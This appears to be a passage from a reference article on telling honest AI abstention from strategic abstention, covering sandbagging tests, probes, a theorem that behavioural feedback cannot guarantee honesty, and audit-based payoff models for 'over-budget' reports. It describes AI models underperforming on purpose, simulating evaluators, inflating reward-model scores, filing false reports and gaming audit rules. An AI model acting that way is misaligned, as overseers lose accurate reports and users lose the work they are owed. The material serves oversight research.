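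The web page *Sandbagging* says that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts from evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview for signs including refusal and low helpfulness, as well as deliberate inaccuracy. Such a grader could notice a suspicious "I don't know", but it would still have to decide whether the model knew the answer.

### Tests that separate the causes

An evaluator can change one part of the situation and see whether the system still abstains. The table gives the simplest prediction for each cause, although a real model may abstain for several reasons at once.

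| Change | Real uncertainty | Habit | Avoided effort | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require an answer | Many errors | Fewer errors | Fewer errors, if the model does the work | Fewer errors, or deliberate ones |
| Remove the penalty for errors | Answers | Little change | Answers, if a likely success pays more than stopping | Depends on the model's aim |
| Allow more computation | Answers more, where it helps | Little change | Little change | Little change |
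| Change what follows from a high total score | No change | No change | No change | Abstains more or less often |

If a model declines a question that it reliably answers correctly in other settings, inability is an unlikely explanation. Establishing that reliability takes many samples. A model with a 75% chance of being right gets eight out of eight one time in ten, so a perfect record over eight attempts doesn't prove that it should answer at λ = 3. It takes 29 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that the model's chance of being right is at least 90%.

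Even then, a model's success under other conditions doesn't show why it abstained. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team try to identify which ones did. The second team classified one model correctly, then two after it was allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved the others too. A developer can therefore use such training to recover hidden ability, but an improvement doesn't prove that the model had been hiding anything. These models were deliberately trained to underperform, and models that underperform without such training might respond differently.

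**Changed rewards with the question held fixed.** The evaluator can change the reward for each answer or the consequences of the total score. A calibrated model should adjust the confidence it requires before answering when the reward for each answer changes, but ignore the consequences of the total score. The large swings in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy are evidence of deliberate underperformance because the consequences had no bearing on which answers were right. But the model may have inferred that the person asking wanted a low score and tried to oblige. A lack of response is also hard to interpret, because a model may not calculate with the stated numbers, as GPT-5 mini apparently didn't in Zong and colleagues' experiment.

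One test is to give the model more time or computation. A model that abstains because it has run out of tokens should then answer more questions. A model that refuses after one line regardless of the limit wasn't short of tokens, but it may not be avoiding effort either. Training under a low limit could have taught it to give up on long problems, and the habit could persist after the limit changes.

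To test an over-budget report, the evaluator should vary the reviewer's time and keep the AI's computation fixed. If the AI says that the reviewer can't check the code in an hour, it should withdraw the report when she has 40 hours and 40 are enough. A plain "I don't know" shouldn't depend on how much time she has. This comparison can reveal reports that don't depend on the budget at all, but an AI could also learn to make fewer reports whenever the prompt mentions more hours, without estimating how long the check would take.

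**Internal probes.** A probe can show that a model's activations contain information missing from its answer, as in the Datalog models that called every goal derivable, but it doesn't show why the information is missing. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, probes trained to detect deception correctly flagged one underperforming model but also wrongly flagged harmless ones. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each layer of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 favoured the word "Unknown". The signal grew in the later layers when "Unknown" was an option, but it was almost the same for questions the model declined and those it got wrong when it had to answer. That signal alone can't distinguish an unnecessary abstention from a justified one.

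A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its activations, but it doesn't reliably show why the model abstained either. Ling and colleagues used a classifier to identify what the reasoning behind each "Unknown" had concluded. It found the correct label in 40.6% of cases and a wrong one in 37.4%, which they take as evidence that the models often reached the right answer and then discarded it. But many of the right conclusions could be lucky guesses, because wrong ones were almost as common. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, some abstentions cited a logical contradiction instead of effort. The stated reasons were similar whether the abstention avoided an error or gave up a question that other versions of the model often got right. OpenAI reports that late in one reinforcement learning run, a model reasoned about its situation so elaborately that researchers struggled to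 tell whether it thought it was being tested.

### Why feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty

Rewarding honest replies on questions with known answers may not train strategic abstention away. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that such feedback can't guarantee an honest system, even if all of it is correct. "Latent knowledge" here means what an AI knows about facts that its overseer can't observe.

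In their model, the AI receives some information, x, and a question about a fact, Y. An evaluator forms her own best guess, E, and gives the AI 1 point if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. Two policies are possible:

- The honest AI gives the answer that is most likely to be true, the y that maximises P(Y = y | x).
- The "evaluation simulator" gives the answer that the evaluator is most likely to accept, the y that maximises P(E = y | x).

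Suppose the reviewer trains an AI on 10,000 small code changes that she can check completely, so that E equals Y every time. The honest AI and the simulator would both earn 10,000 points, so the rewards don't favour either one. She then asks about the 4,000-line change, which contains a flaw that she would miss. The honest AI says "not safe" and the simulator says "safe".

The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training questions but would make some on other questions. Suppose also that, for all the developers know, the training procedure could produce any AI that performs optimally in training. Then it may produce the simulator. The proof is that a simulator exists and performs optimally on every training question, so the procedure can't exclude it.

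The result is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose she always approves code with a certain kind of flaw. For that code, "not safe" earns 0 and "safe" earns 1, so any AI that maximises its reward must be a simulator. This second theorem needs extra conditions, including that the AI's answer affects nothing except its reward. Random mistakes that the AI can't predict don't necessarily have this effect.

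Friedl and colleagues make several assumptions that favour the developer. The AI and its overseers describe the world with the same variables, every question asks for the value of one of these variables, and the AI isn't mistaken about the information it receives. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make honesty harder to obtain, or even to define.

The most important assumption is indifference. The abstract says that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but the formal theorem covers only strategies that are indifferent in this sense. If a network could learn honest policies more easily than it could learn to simulate an evaluator, training might favour honest policies, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Developers would need evidence of such a preference before relying on it, and the training rewards can't provide it. The theorem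 also gives no probability, so it is compatible with a procedure that produces honest systems 99% of the time.

Other approaches also remain open. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on the AI's internal workings, which could distinguish two systems that behave identically in training. An evaluator who made no mistakes on any question, inside or outside training, would also remove the difference between the policies. A sound proof checker comes close for questions that have formal proofs, but no such evaluator is available for over-budget questions.

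The theorem also does not contradict the results on proper scoring rules, which make honesty the best strategy while answers are being scored. Friedl and colleagues ask for training that produces an AI that stays honest afterwards, when its answers are no longer rewarded.

In the formal model, the AI always gives its best guess and can't abstain. But a more general lemma behind the theorem applies to any two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour elsewhere. For example, one AI might aim to report a question as over-budget when the check would exceed the budget, and another when the overseer would accept the report. If she judges every report correctly during training, both goals earn the same reward. Adding the tests above to training would rule out some alternatives, such as reporting every long question as over-budget, but only through cases where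 the overseer already knows whether the report is true.

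## Audits, escalation and evidence for an over-budget report

A reward for over-budget reports has to discourage the AI both from bluffing on over-budget questions and from reporting a question as over budget when the reviewer could have settled it in her hour. As the certificate experiments suggested, it must therefore be higher than the reward for a bluff and lower than the reward for an honest attempt. In some cases no reward meets both conditions unless the overseer also audits some of the reports.

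### What a report should pay

The following payoff model is this reference's own illustration. Suppose the AI can tell which questions are over-budget. It earns u for every over-budget report and 1 for every answer that passes the reviewer's check, and it loses λ for every error she catches. A bluff on an over-budget question passes her limited check with probability m. She can settle a manageable question within the budget, so she catches every error on it. Doing the work on a manageable question lowers the AI's payoff by e in effort and gives a right answer with probability p. The reviewer also audits a random share a of the over-budget reports, spending whatever it takes to find out whether each question was over-budget, and deducts a fine F if it wasn't.

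| Question | What the AI does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Over-budget | Reports it | u |
| Over-budget | Bluffs | m − λ(1 − m) |
| Manageable | Works on it and answers | p − λ(1 − p) − e |
| Manageable | Reports it as over-budget | u − aF |

Honesty pays at least as well in both cases when

m − λ(1 − m) ≤ u ≤ p − λ(1 − p) − e + aF.

When λ = 1, m = 0.6, p = 0.7 and e = 0.3, a bluff earns 0.2 on average and honest work earns 0.1. Without audits, no reward u for an over-budget report works, because u would have to be at least 0.2 and at most 0.1. If the reviewer audits one report in ten and the penalty for a false report is 2 points, a false report loses 0.2 on average, and any u from 0.2 to 0.3 works.

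A larger error penalty is a poor substitute for audits. At λ = 3, rewards from −0.6 to −0.5 for an over-budget report would satisfy both conditions without any audits. But an AI that can say "I don't know" for 0 points would prefer that to the report's negative reward, and also to honest work, which would now earn −0.5.

The audits have to be fairly accurate. Suppose an audit catches a false report with probability g and wrongly flags an honest one with probability f. An honest report then earns u − afF on average, and a false one earns u − agF. With the numbers above, a workable reward exists only if g exceeds f by at least 0.5.

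In the model, every unsupported answer also has the same chance of passing. But an AI that is nearly sure the 4,000 lines are safe might expect "safe" to pass 95% of the time and earn 0.9 on average. It would then report only if u were at least 0.9, which would require auditing 40% of reports with the same fine. The overseer can avoid this by letting the AI submit its answer with the report, and rewarding the answer only if someone confirms it.

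### Auditing claims of inability

Economists call a similar problem costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a firm that knows how much its project earned and an investor who can find out only through a costly audit. If the firm's announcement determines whether there is an audit, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. When the project does well, the firm pays a fixed amount without an audit. When earnings fall below a certain level, the firm declares that it can't pay in full and is audited. The unaudited payment has to be fixed because the firm would otherwise report whichever earnings required the smallest payment without an audit.

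Townsend then showed that auditing a random share of low-earnings claims can work better than auditing all of them. Suppose a firm owes 100 and its project earned 150. If it falsely claims to have earned 60 and hands that over, it keeps 90 instead of 50. If the firm loses everything when an audit exposes the lie, auditing 45% of such claims, rather than all of them, is enough to make lying unprofitable on average.

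An over-budget report resembles the firm's claim that it can't pay, which is why the payoff model includes random audits of a share of reports. The comparison fails for answers, because an investor can see whether the money has arrived and doesn't need to audit a firm that pays in full. A reviewer who receives an answer may have received a bluff, so she has to check answers as well as reports. The weakness of her check on answers determines the minimum reward for a report.

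### Frequent small fines or rare large ones

In the payoff model, only the product of the audit rate and the fine, aF, matters, so auditing 2% of reports with a fine of 10 works as well as auditing 20% with a fine of 1. An experiment on a different kind of misconduct suggests that these combinations are not equally effective in training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against a flawed reward model (a network that predicts human preferences), whose scores it learned to inflate. They audited a random share of responses, replacing the flawed score with one from stronger reward models and fining the response in proportion to any overrating beyond a set tolerance. They varied the share and the size of the fine but kept their product at 1. Two judge models then compared the trained model's responses with those it gave before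 reinforcement learning.

| Share audited | Fine multiplier | How often the judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, since a few heavily penalized responses dominate each update when penalties are rare and large. Over-budget reports would have a similar problem. If GRPO samples eight false reports on a manageable question, all eight go unaudited 85% of the time at a 2% audit rate, compared with 17% at a 20% rate. When none are audited, the model gets no signal that false reports are penalized.

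Targeted audits, which examined responses that two reward models scored very differently, worked about as well per audit as random ones. But the disagreement between the reward models grew during training, so the rule audited 8.2% of responses instead of the planned 5%. There was weak evidence that responses clustered just below the audit threshold.

Targeting is riskier still if it depends on what the AI writes in its report. A reviewer who wants to save money might audit only the questions that the AI says would take less than ten hours to check, and an AI could then avoid audits by always claiming fifty hours. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a model reports how much each factor influenced its answer and the verifier uses the report to choose which factors to test. Its remedy is to reserve part of the audit budget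 for tests that don't depend on the report. In almost all test cases, a reserve of 10% made truthful reporting better than hiding a factor completely, although the paper's theorem doesn't rule out smaller distortions.

Large fines can also weaken the auditor's motive to audit. In Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, the auditor is a second AI that earns points for catching misconduct and pays for each audit. At the game's equilibrium, it audits with probability

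(solver's gain from misconduct) / (solver's reward for passing − its reward when caught).

Doubling the denominator halves the audit rate but doesn't change the rate of misconduct, because misconduct settles at the level that just makes auditing worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust both systems' rewards during training. On programming tasks, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best baseline, and it kept the solver from abstaining almost every time, as it did when trained alone. The payoff model ignores the reviewer's incentive to audit less when false reports are rare. It assumes that the reviewer keeps auditing one report in ten even after months without finding a false one.

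### Paying for an answer that nobody confirms

A suitable payment rule can sometimes make the true answer pay best even when nobody checks whether the answer is right. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) proves this for counting problems, such as how many of the 2^n settings of n switches satisfy a list of conditions. The prover, who can solve the problem, sends only a number y. The verifier tries one random setting, treats y/2^n as the stated probability that it satisfies the conditions, and pays according to a version of the Brier score. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the true count earns the highest average payment. The result covers #P, the class of problems that ask for the number of solutions when each solution is easy to check.

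The reviewer could use the same method to ask how many of the 4,000 lines contain a flaw. She would read one random line and pay the AI based on its answer and whether that line is flawed. Under Azar and Micali's rule, stating a share q when the true share is p lowers the AI's expected payment by 2(p − q)². If one line is flawed and the AI says that none are, its expected payment falls by 2/4,000², or about 0.0000001, where the largest possible payment is 2.

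That would be enough for a prover that responds to any gain, however small. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) points out that a lazy prover may not give the right answer unless doing so raises its payment by some minimum amount. The effort cost e has the same effect in the payoff model, and random variation in training would hide such a small difference. Rational proofs are therefore more useful for asking what share of the functions lack tests, where a careless answer could be far from the truth, than for asking whether a single line is dangerous.

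### Rewarding a report that names the obstacle

An AI can write "you can't check this" with no effort, so an overseer may want to give a larger reward for a report that explains why. The closest experiment concerns questions that nobody can answer from the information given. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to identify what information is missing from such questions. One example gives a condition that determines x and asks for x² + y, without defining y.

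About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. On those, "I don't know" earned 0.3, plus another 0.7 if a second model judged that the explanation matched a reference. Any other reply earned 0. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. Correct formatting earned a further point on both kinds of question. Before this stage, the model learned from worked examples of both kinds.

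| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Abstain-R1 without the −1 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

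Abstain-R1, a small model, identified the missing information more often than the much larger DeepSeek-R1, though most of its gain over the untrained model came from examples in the prompt. It still declined to answer a fifth of the questions that included enough information to answer.

Removing the penalty for a false "I don't know" had the effect the payoff model would predict. Suppose the AI would solve a question half the time if it is answerable, and could name what is missing if it isn't. With the penalty, declining earns more reward on average only when the AI is more than 60% sure that the question is unanswerable, and removing the penalty lowers that threshold to 33%.

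Liang and colleagues reward the model for recognising defective questions but penalise it for admitting its own ignorance. On an answerable question that the model can't solve, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point, so the model does better by guessing. This is a serious fault if the aim is honest reporting. A scheme for over-budget reports would need to penalise wrong answers more heavily than mistaken reports.

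A developer could adapt the method by taking questions with known 40-hour checks and giving the reviewer one hour. The full reward would go to a report that names the part of the check that takes so long. Requiring an explanation also discourages false reports if a convincing false explanation is harder to produce than a true one. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models a proposer that gains V if a misleading submission is accepted and loses L if an audit exposes it. By the paper's own payoffs, honesty is the better choice when

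(chance of detection) × (V + L) ≥ V − (cost of false evidence) + (cost of honest evidence).

The printed condition reverses the signs of the two costs. With V = L = 1, the audits have to expose half of the misleading submissions if true and false evidence cost the same, but only 40% if false evidence costs 0.2 more. Language models can write plausible excuses with very little computation, so the evidence has to be something the reviewer can test.

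### Why it is hard to prove that no cheap check exists

An auditor can refute an over-budget report with one quick check, such as running an input that crashes the code. To confirm the report, the auditor would have to rule out every check that fits within the budget, including those nobody has thought of.

Complexity theory suggests that this problem has no general solution. If a statement has a formal proof of at most N steps, the proof itself is evidence of that. The claim that no such proof exists is among the hardest in coNP, the class of claims that have a quickly checkable refutation when they are false. Azar and Micali cite a theorem that some coNP problems lie outside MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a fast checker can test reliably. The theorem depends on the standard conjecture that the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of ever harder classes of problems,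 doesn't collapse to one of its lower levels. If the conjecture holds, no general method can supply short, checkable evidence that a statement has no short proof, so confirming an over-budget report can itself exceed the budget.

Proofs are possible when the kinds of check are restricted. If the reviewer can only read lines one at a time, and any line could contain the flaw, she has to read all 4,000 to be certain. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a review in which a person accepts an AI's claim after it passes enough local checks, and rejects it at the first failure or if time runs out. If just one of the 4,000 lines is flawed, it takes about 12,000 random checks to lower the chance of accepting the claim to 5%, which is more than reading every line once because random picks repeat. Human mistakes make long reviews less reliable, since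 a true claim would pass 200 checks only 13% of the time if the reviewer misjudged 1% of them.

This calculation shows that line-by-line reading exceeds her budget. It doesn't exclude a quicker method, such as a program that proves a whole class of flaws absent. An AI could offer weaker evidence that covers more methods:

- It could list the steps of the quickest check it knows, so that the reviewer can time a few at random. If there are 300 steps and her sample averages eight minutes each, that check would take 40 hours.
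- It could show that anyone who settled the question quickly could also solve a problem that has long defeated experts, such as factoring a very large number.
- A second AI could earn a reward for finding a quick check. If it fails, the report becomes more credible, but only to the extent that the second AI is good at finding such checks.

Auditors might work for 40 hours before finding an input that shows the crash in one minute. The AI's over-budget report was then false in the sense that a quick check existed, but the AI may have had no way to find it. Fining the AI anyway would discourage honest reports, but excusing it whenever it might not have known about the input would protect an AI that found the input and kept quiet. Auditors again have to tell honest abstention from strategic abstention.

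### Passing the question to a larger budget

An overseer can also treat a non-answer as a reason to try again with more resources. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this with the models they had trained at different error penalties (λ). Their cascade queries the most cautious model first (λ = 10), then those trained at 5, 2, 1 and 0, and stops at the first answer. On the Knights and Knaves puzzles, it got 88.1% right and 11.5% wrong, with an average of 2.2 queries. On MATH, it got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries, while a majority vote among 16 answers from the λ = 0 model got 91.1%.

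The final step of the MATH cascade, which adds the λ = 0 model, improves the score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.46. Without that model, the cascade answered 88.5% of problems correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, and left 4.6% unanswered. Adding it raised correct answers by 1.4 percentage points and wrong answers by 3.1.

Asking the same model again can also help, because its responses vary somewhat. On the puzzles, the λ = 1 model's correct answers rose from 77.5% with one query to 92.5% with up to 64, and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so wrong answers rose from 3% to 7%. About 79% of the additional answers were right, compared with 96% of those on the first attempt.

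Re-asking undoes some of the caution that training produced. A model that abstains on a puzzle 95% of the time has a 96% chance of answering at least once in 64 attempts, and the procedure keeps that answer. Re-asking raised the score at λ = 1, but it would lower the score at any penalty above about 3.75.

Both methods give the AI more computation, but an over-budget report calls for more reviewing time, for instance from a team that has 40 hours for the question. This changes the incentive to report, because whatever the AI gains from the team's work becomes part of u. Suppose the AI shares the credit when the team settles the question, and this earns it 0.8 on average. In the earlier example, the reward for a report had to be at most 0.3, so the AI would now report manageable questions as over budget too and leave the work to the team. Deducting 0.5 to 0.6 for each escalation would bring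 the reward back into the range that works.

### When reports use up the reserve

A full review also serves as an audit, since the team will often notice that an hour would have been enough. The share of reports it can audit then depends on how many it receives. Suppose an AI system makes 400 code changes a week and the company reserves 400 hours for full reviews, enough for ten at 40 hours each. With the fine still at 2 points, the payoff model gives these results:

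| Reports a week | Share reviewed in full | Average fine for a false report | Payments that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.20 to 1.10 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| 200 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 only |
| 400 | 2.5% | 0.05 | None |

If the payment is 0.25, a false report earns 0.15 more than honest work before any fine. False reports become worthwhile once there are more than about 133 reports a week, and each additional report makes an audit less likely for all the others. The ten reviews are then split between false reports and questions that really are over budget.

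Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a similar result for people who apply for benefits or credit. There is an equilibrium in which everyone claims the best-paid category if the number of audits is at most nβ, where n is the number of applicants and β is the extra payment for that category over the next one, divided by the fine. Treating each code change as an applicant gives β = 0.15/2 = 0.075, so the company would need more than 30 full reviews a week, or 1,200 hours, to rule out a flood of reports. With only ten reviews, honest reporting can last as long as reports are rare, but a flood would also sustain itself. Reinforcement learning could plausibly lead to such a flood, because it scores each response separately and a single response hardly affects the audit rate.

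Ten reviews would be enough if the penalty were above 6 points, but each report would then have only a 2.5% chance of an audit, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models learn poorly from rare, heavy penalties. Lowering the reward for reports when they surge helps only until the reward reaches 0.2, where bluffing starts to earn more than reporting.

The company could also test the evidence in each report before deciding which questions get a full review. Timing three steps of eight minutes each would take 24 minutes per report, or 160 hours for all 400, and leave enough time for six full reviews. This would expose reports that exaggerate how long the listed check takes, but not those that leave out a quicker check.
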